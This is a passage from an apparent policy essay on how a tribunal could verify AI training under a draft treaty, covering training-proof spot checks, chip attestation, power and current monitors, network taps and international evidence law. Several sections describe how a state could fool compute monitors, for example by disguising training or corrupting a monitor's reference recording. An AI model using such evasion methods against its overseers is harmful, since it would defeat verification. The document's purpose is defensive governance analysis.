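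*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) relies partly on the fact that a model is usually slightly better at predicting text it has just seen than comparable text it hasn't. Each checkpoint therefore carries traces of the latest batches, which a verifier can look for without repeating any training. The test takes little compute, but Liu and Sharma found in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that it could not reliably detect extra data mixed in with the declared data.

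Researchers have since defeated some of the early schemes. Newer ones set the order of events carefully. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking outsourced training, the trainer deposits fingerprints of its checkpoints before anyone draws the intervals for audit, so it cannot repair an interval after learning that an auditor will check it.

Random checks catch large frauds quickly. Suppose a share *s* of the segments between checkpoints is fabricated. One randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 1 − *s*, so *k* of them are all genuine with probability of at most

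(1 − *s*)ᵏ

If 10 per cent of a run is fabricated, ten checks miss the fraud up to 35 per cent of the time. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SciCheck* that 29 checks are enough to catch it at least 95 per cent of the time.

Hourly checkpoints would divide the respondent's 29.1 days of training into about 700 segments. Rerunning 29 of them would occupy the same cluster for 29 hours and use about 4×10²² FLOP. If the replays count together as one training run, that is four times the draft's reporting threshold. Article VII provides for rerunning declared workloads, so the technical body would presumably approve the replays.

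Spot checks are likely to miss a rare false segment. By the same formula, if only one segment in 700 is false, 29 checks have about a 4 per cent chance of finding it. A tribunal measuring the amount of computation can accept this, since one hour makes little difference to the total. A miss would matter much more if the charge were that someone had briefly trained the model on forbidden data.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on 1,620 honest and fraudulent training runs. It rejected none of the honest runs for two types of model and 4.4 per cent for the third, and it accepted between 4 and 6 per cent of the fraudulent ones. Nearly all the frauds it missed had only a tenth of the training fabricated. The researchers also tried to detect fabrication from a run's reported statistics, such as the size of each change to the weights. When the cheat had copied genuine statistics from earlier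 in the run, this worked barely better than chance. A tribunal should therefore not trust a loss curve just because it looks right.

These models had at most 500,000 weights, while the respondent's has 35 billion. Checking a run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mostly because the verifier trained a complete model for comparison. The spot checks alone took under 1.5 seconds and caught about as many frauds as the full check.

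Nguyen and colleagues save storage by drawing the segments for audit during training and deleting the rest. That works if everyone accepts the draw, but a tribunal that takes up the case two months later could not choose its own segments. Hourly checkpoints of the respondent's model over the full 29.1 days would fill roughly 300 terabytes. A government that can buy 1,024 H100s can also afford that much storage, so a treaty should require it to keep all of these checkpoints.

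Liu and Sharma come closer to a realistic scale. Their software keeps a signed record of every update to the weights and replays a random 1 per cent of updates during training. On a model with 2 billion weights, this made training at most 19 per cent slower and used at most 11 per cent more memory. The software almost always detected when enough data had been added, removed or substituted to affect the model. But part of it runs on the trainer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify that part. This assumption is reasonable for a university laboratory, but less reasonable for a state with a signals-intelligence agency.

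Shavit proposed doing the checking on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. A review of such proposals, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), still classifies this approach as "requires R&D".

### Why honest chips disagree

An expert who reruns a segment correctly may still get slightly different weights. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the answer. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit format with the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding the two large numbers first gives 0, and adding 1 gives 1. If the chip instead adds 1 to −65,504 first, it rounds the result, −65,503, back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

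A chip splits long sums among thousands of small processing units, and different chips split and round them differently. Badash and colleagues ran the same short calculation on two Nvidia chips. The A100 returned the correct answer, 0.0020, and the L40S returned 0. Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, and each result feeds into the next, so the differences can grow.

Most verifiers therefore accept a result that is close enough. Nguyen and colleagues measured the error as a share of the distance the weights had moved during the segment. A perfect match scores 0, and a fabricated segment in which the weights never moved scores 1. Some honest reruns of their image-recognition models differed so much that the researchers had to set the tolerance as high as 0.84. In one fraudulent run, the trainer computed only 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the segment passed with a score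 of 0.58.

Software can remove the disagreement altogether. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained on 48 H100s. The training software makes every type of chip add in the same order and round in the same way, so anyone can replay a step on an ordinary graphics card or even a laptop processor and should get the published result, down to the last bit. Training this way took about five times as long as ordinary training, so the respondent's 29 days would have become nearly five months.

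Badash and colleagues leave the original run unchanged and have the checker imitate it. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips, including the H100's, add and round numbers, and reproduced their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. This adds almost no work for the trainer, but the checker must know which chip did the original computation. Matrix multiplication is also only part of training. The order in which a cluster combines results from its 1,024 chips affects the outcome too, so the developer's software has to fix or record that order.

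| Method | Largest model tested | Extra cost | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times a retraining, for the verifier | Rejected 0 to 4.4% of honest runs; accepted 4 to 6% of fraudulent ones |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory, for the trainer | Almost certain to detect meaningful changes to the data |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion weights | About five times ordinary training | A replayed step matches exactly or fails |

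### Runs that nobody declared

All these methods start from a declared run. The respondent could pass every recomputation of its five reported runs and still have carried out a sixth. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, separates two tasks for auditors, who must check that the computing they can see was used as claimed and that none is hidden from them.

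Dean and Larsen argue that their basic logging method would not withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Six per cent of the respondent's reported chip time is 43,000 chip-hours, so the whole sixth run would fall within that error.

Recomputation helps a little, because the experts can time it. If the same code on the same chips reaches 42 per cent utilisation instead of the reported 40, all six runs could have fitted into the 29.1 days. Timing might reveal a difference of that size, unless the respondent slows the machines down during the test.

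*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a stronger check. Equipment at the edge of the data centre would fingerprint and timestamp all traffic in and out, and the state would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The equipment would have to be installed beforehand, and it would not detect chips in a building nobody knows about. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly, but limit it much more when an auditor can also rerun the declared work.

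Most of this is still research. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, lists evidence about training, including the amount of computation used, as a direction for future work.

### What courts do with doubtful documents

International courts admit almost any evidence and then decide how much weight to give it, whereas a domestic criminal court may exclude a stolen or unsigned document. The ICJ's rules on evidence are mostly about procedure. A party needs the other side's consent or the court's permission to submit documents late, and the court can ask either party for documents or visit a site.

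The ICJ accepted illegally obtained evidence in its first case. After two British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel in 1946, the British navy swept Albanian waters without permission and recovered 22 mines. The court held in 1949 that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still used the mines as evidence against Albania. A respondent is therefore unlikely to get a scheduler log excluded on the ground that an employee stole it.

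In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's military activities in the Congo, the ICJ said it treats evidence with caution if it was prepared specially for the case or comes from a single source. It prefers evidence from the time of the events by people with direct knowledge, and it gives particular attention to statements that go against the interest of the state making them. A scheduler log is good evidence in terms of timing, because a machine writes it while the job runs. The whistleblower's copy is weaker, since it comes from one person and nobody else has confirmed it.

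In a territorial dispute with Bahrain, Qatar relied on 82 historical documents, and Bahrain challenged their authenticity in 1997. The court told Qatar to report on the question. Qatar's own experts disagreed with one another, and Qatar said it would no longer rely on the documents, so the court never had to decide whether they were forged.

Two sets of guidelines deal with digital material in more detail, though neither binds the ICJ. The UN human rights office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, published the Berkeley Protocol in 2020 for investigators who collect evidence from the open internet. Investigators should record where, when and how they obtained each item, save the surrounding data, calculate a fingerprint at once, keep an untouched original and log everyone who handles it. They should then assess the source, the file and the content separately.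 The same steps could also be used for a leaked log, even though it is not open-source material.

The Leiden Guidelines, by researchers at Leiden University, draw on the practice of international criminal courts. They cover call data records, which a telephone company's computers generate automatically, much as a scheduler generates its log. Under the Guidelines, a party that submits such records should be ready to explain how the system produced and stored them, preferably through a witness who knows the system. The whistleblower may be the only such witness on the complainant's side.

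### The documents on Iran's alleged studies

The closest precedent for the whistleblower's copy is a case handled by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In 2005 the United States showed the agency documents that reportedly came from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. They described work on a uranium compound known as green salt, tests of high explosives and detonators, and a redesign of the Shahab-3 missile's nose to carry what looked like a nuclear warhead. The IAEA called this work the "alleged studies". With later additions, the documents ran to more than a thousand pages.

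Iran called the documents forged and fabricated. In 2008 it gave the agency a 117-page assessment, largely about defects in their form and format. Iranian officials also pointed out that supposedly secret papers bore no classification stamps. But Iran did not dispute that some of the information, including the names of people and organisations, was accurate. It said the activities had been civilian or had involved conventional weapons.

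The IAEA had received much of the material only in electronic form, so it could not examine paper, ink or signatures. The states that supplied the material would not let the agency give Iran copies, and Iran complained, with some justification, that it could not answer documents it did not have. Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general until 2009, said the agency had limited means of authenticating the documents independently.

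The IAEA therefore tested the contents by comparing the documents with information from more than ten states, purchasing and travel records, interviews and its own inspections. It checked whether the technical details, people, organisations and dates were consistent with one another. The papers included routine correspondence of the kind a real programme produces, and a forger would have had to invent a great deal of it without contradictions. In November 2011, under a new director general, Yukiya Amano, the agency judged the information credible overall.

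The journalist Gareth Porter disputed this in *Manufactured Crisis* (2014), arguing that the missile drawings showed an old nose design that Iran was already replacing, as a badly informed forger might have drawn it. A secret project could, however, have started from the missile then in service. Porter's objection is fair, but it concerns one group of documents, and the IAEA based its judgement on how the whole collection matched other evidence.

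The agency treated some of the documents as better than others. In its final assessment of December 2015, it described the green-salt process as technically flawed and inferior to what Iran already had in its declared programme. It concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003 and had carried out some activities afterwards. It also concluded that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. In 2018 Israeli agents removed a large archive from a Tehran warehouse. Iran dismissed the archive as fake too, but IAEA inspectors later found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared.

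Checking what a document says can also expose a forgery, and much faster. In 2003 the IAEA examined letters that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger. One, dated 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The agency told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic.

The IAEA thus never needed a chain of custody for the laptop. But it had a thousand pages to check against outside facts, took ten years to reach its final assessment, and for most of that time used its judgment that the material was "credible" to justify asking Iran questions. A tribunal with one disputed line in a log has much less evidence to check, and it has to decide whether a breach occurred.

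### Secrecy

The respondent can reasonably fear that a lawsuit is an easy way to steal its model. The MIRI draft keeps code and data at the training site as far as possible and allows closed technical sessions. The ICJ can also close its hearings, and must do so if both parties demand it. But its Statute gives each party a copy of every document the other produces, so the complainant couldn't show the whistleblower's file to the judges alone.

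Under Article X of the draft, the technical body and the parties may disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, and retaliation is itself a breach. But a copied log may still identify the whistleblower if it shows when it was copied and from which account. If the complainant removes those details, it also removes some of the best evidence that the copy is genuine.

Under the International Bar Association's rules on evidence, an arbitral tribunal that should not see a document itself can appoint an independent expert, bound to confidentiality, to review it and report on whether the objection to producing it is justified. A treaty could let experts report on the merits of the dispute as well. They would bring their own computer to the data centre, replay the chosen segments there, and leave the computer behind. They would need to take out only the fingerprints, the timings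 and a record of whether each segment matched.

None of this helps if the state refuses access. Article IV allows the technical body to deny permission for a run if a state does not provide enough access to its data, but this is no threat once the run is over. The ICJ can ask for documents and take formal note of a refusal, but it has been timid about drawing conclusions from one. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain withheld naval orders as secret, and the court declined to infer anything from this that the events themselves did not support. In the Bosnian genocide case, decided in 2007, Serbia produced minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. The court did not demand the full text, and said only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the court might draw its own conclusions. A treaty on AI training would need to specify what follows from a refusal, including whether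 the burden of proof shifts.

### The copy of the scheduler records

The tribunal should admit the whistleblower's copy. It should then have an expert fingerprint the file, seal the original, and take a statement about how and when the whistleblower made the copy. These steps can't make up for the lack of a fingerprint from the time of the runs. The respondent's official log has the same defect, since the respondent has held it throughout. The tribunal therefore shouldn't presume that the official version is the true one.

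A forger with inside access would probably add one line to a genuine log. The tribunal therefore has to test the disputed entry, because it will learn little from a match between the rest of the copy and the respondent's records.

Schedulers usually number jobs in sequence, and training software often writes the job number into its own files. Suppose the copy lists the sixth run as job 4127. The official log should also contain a job 4127, even if that job was a failed test. If the respondent deleted the entry and renumbered everything after it, the new numbers may no longer match those in checkpoints that the technical body already holds. If the numbers do match and the official log lists job 4127 as a five-minute test, the copy is probably false.

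A run on all 1,024 chips could not have taken place while those chips were producing checkpoints for a reported run. So the complainant must find a gap of about a day and a half, or show that the reported runs finished faster than the respondent says.

If the entry passes all these tests, it would be strong evidence that a job occupied the chips for about 35,000 chip-hours, but a scheduler does not record what a job computes. The figure of 5×10²² FLOP presumably comes from multiplying those hours by the chips' speed at 40 per cent utilisation. If the job was training, it would have passed the reporting threshold at any utilisation above 8 per cent, which nearly all training achieves. (Gensyn's reproducible run, at about 5 per cent, is a rare exception.) If the job was inference, the training limits don't apply to it. To prove a sixth training run, the complainant needs evidence beyond the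 copy that connects the job to training, such as its code, a checkpoint or a witness who worked on it.

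## What chips and buildings can prove

Both versions of the scheduler log came from inside the respondent's data centre. A tribunal would rather have evidence that the respondent couldn't edit, such as readings from a power meter that inspectors installed. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists hardware mechanisms as one of four ways to check on AI developers, along with audits, software records and protection for whistleblowers. Article VII of the MIRI draft lets the technical body use on-chip mechanisms and measurements of power, heat and network traffic, but gives a tribunal no guidance on what to conclude from them.

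| Evidence | What it measures | State at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which software a machine loaded | In commercial use to protect customers' data |
| Power meter for the building | How much electricity the site used, and when | Ordinary equipment; methods for recognising training are at the simulation stage |
| Current sensor on a chip | Rapid changes in the current the chip draws | Laboratory tests on single chips |
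| Network tap | Volume and timing of traffic between machines | Published designs |
| Cap on links between chips | How fast the chips could exchange data | A proposal that needs only ordinary network equipment |
| Cryptographic proof | Which weights produced a given output | A research prototype for inference |

### Statements signed by a chip

An attestation is a statement, signed by a chip's hardware, about what the chip is or what it ran. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the hardware fingerprints the software it loads and signs the fingerprint with that key. An inspector can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compare the fingerprint with the fingerprint of the software the state declared.

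AI companies use attestation to assure customers that nobody else can read their prompts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that Intel, AMD and Nvidia supply the hardware and that OpenAI was testing such a service in November. Public logs can store the signed statements that attestation produces, so an auditor can later check what ran on a given day.

If the respondent's chips had produced attestations throughout, those attestations could have confirmed that the five reported runs used the code the inspectors approved. But an attestation identifies a program, and the same training program can run for an hour or a month, on any data. The program would have to record how long it ran and what data it used. A chip also cannot sign a statement now about what it ran two months ago unless somebody saved the record at the time. The tribunal could draw a conclusion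 from a missing attestation for the alleged sixth run only if the treaty required every chip to produce attestations continuously.

Researchers have forged hardware attestations in laboratories. A state that owns the chips and the building has more opportunity to tamper with them than an ordinary cloud customer, so a tribunal should treat a valid signature as good evidence but let the respondent contest it. The complainant may also object. Whoever holds the manufacturer's keys could sign false statements. Nvidia is an American company, so China might not accept its signature in a case brought by the United States, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese manufacturer.

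The surrounding system can also fail while the signatures remain valid. Miller describes how a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. The routing service OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that ran only on attested machines.

### Reading the electricity supply

An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so the respondent's 1,024 chips can draw about 720 kilowatts, excluding cooling. At full draw, the five reported runs would have used about 500 megawatt-hours and the alleged sixth run about 25. That extra 5 per cent could easily go unnoticed in a monthly bill, since warm weather also changes how much power the cooling uses. Readings every few minutes are much more useful because they show when the load rose and fell, and idle chips draw far less power than busy ones.

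A power meter on the whole building cannot easily distinguish training from inference. In earlier work, Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computing an operator can hide. They have since detected training hidden in workloads declared as inference, but they used simulated power traces.

A sensor on a single chip picks up much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of an Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100. They recorded 17 models during inference and three kinds of training, with ten runs of each model for each kind, and added 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier built from labelled recordings could tell training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for model families that were not in its examples. Detection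 fell to between 48 and 88 per cent against one disguise missing from those examples, but a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

To train software on examples of cheating, inspectors must guess how a state will cheat. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what the chip will do, the inspectors record its supply current while it does only that, and the software flags anything that looks different.

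### Kimpson's experiment

Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 GPU for 23.4 hours, across 62 runs of idling, inference, training and other work. The AI model was small, with 168 million weights. The declared work was idling and inference, and all training was forbidden. In some runs, Kimpson tried to disguise training, using five methods in all.

The software divided the recordings into five-second windows and took 25 measurements of how the current varied in each. It learned the normal pattern from declared work recorded on earlier days. Kimpson used further recordings of declared work to set the threshold above which a window counted as suspicious. In continuous monitoring, the software raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows were suspicious, so a single odd reading did not trigger one.

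The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained forbidden training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid training inside declared inference, in episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate is much less certain than the detection rate. The one alarm came during 8.35 hours of idling. The test day included only 28.5 minutes of declared inference, and seeing no alarms in that time is consistent with a true rate as high as 6.3 an hour.

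An alarm means that the chip did something its operator had not declared, which need not be training. The monitor was in alarm almost the whole time the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a run that carried out the steps of training but discarded every change to the weights, so even a correct alarm does not prove that anybody improved a model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which gives inspectors a reason to investigate but may turn out to be an honest mistake.

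The monitor also depends on the recording it learned from, which Kimpson calls the reference. When the reference lacked one kind of declared work, the monitor usually failed in an obvious way. With idling left out, it was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. A corrupt reference is more dangerous, because if the operator trains a model while the inspectors are recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and then raise no alarm during either permitted or forbidden work. Inspectors who check nuclear warheads by comparing them with a known example have the same difficulty, since they must first be sure that the example is a real warhead.

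A respondent that offers a month without monitor alarms as proof of innocence should therefore have to show that the monitors worked. The tribunal would want to know who watched the reference recording and whether it covered several days. In one of Kimpson's checks, a monitor using a reference from a single day flagged 29 per cent of the same declared inference on other days. Inspectors should also have run known training on the chips from time to time to see whether the monitors flagged it. A working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's undisguised training, while one that had failed silently flagged 0.17 per cent. But a monitor can pass that test and still miss training that looks more like the declared work, so the inspectors need test cases that are hard to recognise.

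Kimpson used one chip, one small model and disguises that he did not adapt to the detector. A government would have time to adapt them. The experiment also resembles a site where all training is forbidden, whereas the respondent was allowed to train. The monitor's reference data would have to include the respondent's declared runs, so it might also accept a sixth run of the same kind. The monitor would help most when the respondent had declared the chips idle, because any sustained work then would contradict the declaration.

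### How 81,000 false alarms could still help

Suppose, purely for illustration, that inspectors had put one such monitor on each of the respondent's chips and that the false-alarm rate stayed at one in 8.8 hours. Over the five reported runs, that would give:

1,024 chips × 29.1 days × 24 hours ÷ 8.8 hours ≈ 81,000 false alarms

That is nearly two a minute. The true number could be far lower, or as high as about 4.5 million at the upper limit for inference. Kimpson's test was too short to settle this, and nobody has measured the rate on a large cluster.

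Now suppose the sixth run did take place, and every chip's monitor raised one long alarm during it. There would be 1,024 correct alarms among about 82,000. If an expert picked one at random, the chance that it came from the sixth run would be about 1 in 80, even though the monitors had missed nothing. The chance is low because of the base rate, which is how common a detector's target is among everything it examines. When nearly all the work is innocent, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. The complainant therefore cannot argue that because the monitor catches 99.9 per cent of training, an alarm is 99.9 per cent likely to mean training.

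The alarms are much stronger evidence as a group. At the assumed rate, the 1,024 monitors would start about two false alarms in an average minute. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least 20 starting in the same minute, at any time in the 29.1 days, would be roughly 1 in 650 million. Thousand-chip training would set off nearly every monitor at about the same time and keep them in alarm for a day and a half, whereas Kimpson's one false alarm lasted seconds.

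The calculation depends heavily on the monitors' errors being independent, and the respondent's expert should challenge that assumption. A software update or a change in the power supply could affect every chip at once. Kimpson's own data partly support this objection, because the software flagged 0.1 per cent of the idle windows one day and 9 per cent the next. If readings across a whole building shifted like that, a thousand monitors could all make the same mistake.

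Courts have misjudged statistical evidence before. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons, after a paediatrician testified that the chance of two natural cot deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the figure for one death, although a shared genetic or environmental cause could make a second death more likely. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because of medical test results that the defence had never seen, but it also criticised the statistic. Even a correct figure would not have been the chance that Clark was innocent, because two murders in one family are also extremely rare.

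A tribunal should therefore ask for the whole alarm record, including the quiet periods, and have experts look for a common cause before they calculate any odds. If they find none, and the alarms fill a gap between reported runs on nearly every chip, the tribunal can safely conclude that the chips did undeclared work. It would still have to decide what the work was. Software that has learned from examples of training could be used to classify it, but Kimpson tried two published versions and their results disagreed. One flagged all the declared reading of prompts, an ordinary part of inference, as training, and the other missed one of the hidden training runs entirely.

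### Traffic between the chips

Network traffic is a better way to tell training from inference. When a thousand chips train one model, each processes part of the batch, and they must combine their results at every step. For a model with 35 billion weights, one full set of updates in 16-bit format takes up 70 gigabytes, while a chatbot's answer takes up a few kilobytes. A tap on the cables can record the volume and timing of the traffic even if encryption hides the content.

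Heavy traffic alone does not prove training, because chips that jointly serve a very large model also exchange a lot of data. Developers can also train with methods that need less communication, so light traffic does not rule out training. A network tap also cannot measure the FLOP in a run or identify the model.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes taps that would let inspectors check the content as well. The state would store the evidence itself and hand over only fingerprints of it. Inspectors could later pick a random part of the evidence and require the state to load it into a sealed computer, which would report an answer in a format both sides had agreed on. This would suit a tribunal, which could choose what to examine after the dispute had begun, provided the taps were already in place. Such detail might be worth the trouble because, according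 to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, coarse totals such as a model's training FLOP or the share of chips doing inference reveal little about covert development.

A treaty could instead cap the speed of the links, so that chips can work together in small groups but large groups cannot train one model. Suppose each group of eight chips could exchange only 100 megabytes per second with the rest. Moving the 70 gigabytes required at each training step would take about 12 minutes. If the respondent trained on 4 million tokens per step, its cluster needed about two seconds of computing per step, and under the cap its 20-day pre-training run would have taken more than 18 years.

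Such a cap would give a strong defence to a state accused of a large run at a site meant only for inference. The defence depends on inspectors having sealed the cables, and it doesn't cover small runs. Eight H100s on their own could reach the MIRI draft's reporting threshold in about 37 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The respondent could not use the defence because its chips needed fast links for its permitted runs.

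### What FlashProve proves

Cryptography offers a way to check a computation without trusting the chip or seeing the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype released in November. The provider first publishes a fingerprint that commits it to one set of weights. It can then attach to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short mathematical argument that a computation was correct. Anyone can check it without learning the secret numbers used in the computation.

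The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion per token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that preparing the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 then proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in about 17 seconds. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

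This is a large improvement, but producing the proofs still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. At a ratio of 72, a data centre with 1,024 chips that wanted to prove every reply could serve customers with about 14 of them and would need the other 1,010 for the proofs. Proving a random 1 per cent of replies would still nearly double the chip time. FlashProve also accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), too few for much of what people now do with AI.

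The developers wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees, but they do not promise that the paper, the proofs and the running code match. Pogorelec notes that people have to check this by hand, and an expert witness would have to do so before a tribunal relied on the system.

One use Razzaq intends for FlashProve is supporting rules that pace AI development, because regulators could confirm that chips are serving inference. But a valid proof shows only that particular weights produced a particular reply. The same chips may have trained another model an hour later, and chips elsewhere may have been training all along. To rule out training, inspectors would also have to account for the time between replies and for every chip the state has. In the invented dispute, FlashProve could at most have shown that the respondent's older model wrote the text used in pre-training.

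### Inference first, or training as well?

Researchers disagree about how much of the effort to build verification tools should go into inference. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) compares inference-only verification with training verification. The first would establish that the monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models, which could support a global pause on training. The second would check that training stays within agreed limits. Lui considers the second harder, but it would let some training continue. The proposal *AI 2040* recommends starting with inference and adding verified training later.

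From a judge's point of view, there is a strong case for starting with inference. If a treaty bans all training at a site, nobody has to count FLOP to within two per cent or decide whether five runs should be treated as one. The permitted work is a short list of fixed models, and Kimpson's method performs best under those conditions. A state could also prove compliance without showing its training code to a rival.

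The tools for it are not ready, however. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives three conditions and argues that at least one must hold before checks on inference would substantially slow training with current algorithms:

- Inspectors can account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computation, or for their memory.
- The chips' memory is wiped every few minutes, so that a hidden run would keep losing its progress.
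- Inspectors recompute outputs so strictly that less than 0.01 per cent of the capacity to smuggle out data remains.

Its author knew of no prototype that met any of them. Even the first would leave a gap large enough for the alleged sixth run.

Lui warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on inference-only verification, though she does not argue that it is useless. One good reason for her caution is that states may refuse to sign an agreement that stops all training, including for medicine. The MIRI draft permits training below its limits, so a tribunal applying it must be able to judge training regardless of what researchers work on first. Inference can also contribute to forbidden training elsewhere. A site that ran only inference could have produced the text for the respondent's pre-training run and passed every check.

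In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, thinks a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. On that view, tools for verifying inference should probably come first, because they would get most of the chips back into use soonest. But a treaty that allows limited training from the start shouldn't enter into force while the tools can only verify inference.

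### Thirty and a half days

We now also assume that inspectors in the invented dispute had installed a power meter at the respondent's site. Its readings show that the chips were busy for 30.5 days, against the 29.1 days the respondent declared. The 1.4-day difference is about 34,000 chip-hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is 4.9×10²² FLOP, almost exactly the size of the alleged sixth run.

The match is weaker evidence of a sixth run than it looks. The respondent could have done only the same five runs, over 30.5 days at 38.2 per cent utilisation, and misreported their length. Tests of the chips, a crashed job or ordinary inference could also have kept the site busy.

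The respondent could not explain those 1.4 days by claiming that the older model was writing the training text. Generating the text took 2×10²³ FLOP, which would have needed 2.3 days at the chips' full 16-bit speed. Even in 8-bit format, it would have required utilisation above 80 per cent, which is unrealistic for generating text. The respondent must have generated at least most of the text at another time or place.

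The tribunal should look at when the extra time occurred. If it consists of dozens of short periods next to the reported runs, restarts and slow running explain it well. A single block of 34 hours, with all the chips busy and no reported run in progress, would be much harder to explain innocently. If that block also began and ended at the times in the whistleblower's copy, the readings would support the disputed entry, since the whistleblower didn't control the meter. The support would be weaker if the whistleblower could have known when the chips were busy, because a forger who knew that would have chosen times that matched the readings.

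If the tribunal read these facts in the complainant's favour, it could find that an undeclared job occupied the cluster for about a day and a half. The power readings could not establish that the job was training. A network tap might have settled the question, because 34 hours of synchronised exchanges among all 1,024 chips would be hard to explain as anything else, but the inspectors had installed only a power meter.

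## When the accused state must prove its innocence

The power meter at the respondent's site suggests 1.4 days of undeclared work, but no instrument recorded whether the work was training. If the rest of the evidence on the sixth run is evenly balanced, the complainant loses, because it bears the burden of proof. But the respondent runs the data centre and knows what its chips were doing. Drafters can allow for this with a presumption, a rule that treats one fact as proved once somebody has shown another.

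In many countries the law presumes that a person is dead if nobody has heard from them for seven years. Whoever relies on this presumption must prove the trigger, seven years of silence, but not the presumed fact, death. The presumption is rebuttable, which means that evidence that the person is alive defeats it. A conclusive presumption allows no such evidence. English law conclusively presumes that a child under ten cannot commit a crime, however well a particular nine-year-old understood what he was doing. Although this presumption is worded as a claim about what young children know, it works as a rule about how to treat them.

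Rebuttable presumptions also differ in what the accused must do to overcome them. Under a weak one, the accused only has to produce credible evidence, and the accuser must then prove the case as usual. Under a strong one, the accused has to persuade the tribunal and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

International courts make some allowance for one side's control of the evidence even when a treaty contains no presumption. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ held that Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof. But because Britain could not gather evidence there, the court let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. The court then concluded that nobody could have laid the mines found there without Albania's knowledge. In a 2010 case between Guinea and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it said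 that a government accused of skipping a legal procedure can usually produce documents showing that it followed the procedure, if it did. A tribunal could reason the same way about a data centre, but a treaty can make it clearer in advance what each side must prove.

### What the MIRI draft assumes

Under Article II of the MIRI draft, AI development "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence" if it violates the limits in Article IV and the technical body did not explicitly authorise it. The draft lists no evidence that would rebut this assumption.

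A respondent could argue that the assumption must be rebuttable, since a finding about a state's aims is serious and the text does not expressly rule out a defence. The complainant would point out that the text says "assumed" here but uses "presumption" for chip sales that the technical body should normally approve or refuse. Scher and colleagues also want the agreement to prevent superintelligence built by accident. If building it by accident is as dangerous as building it deliberately, the developer's real aim hardly matters. The assumption is therefore probably conclusive, and a tribunal applying it should write that it assumes the aim rather than that it has found one.

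The assumption helps a complainant only after the complainant has proved that a run took place, that it exceeded a limit and that nobody authorised it. The assumption then connects the run to Article I's general ban on pursuing superintelligence. The respondent's five reported runs all had approval. Even if the tribunal added some of them together, the respondent could answer that the inspectors had authorised every part.

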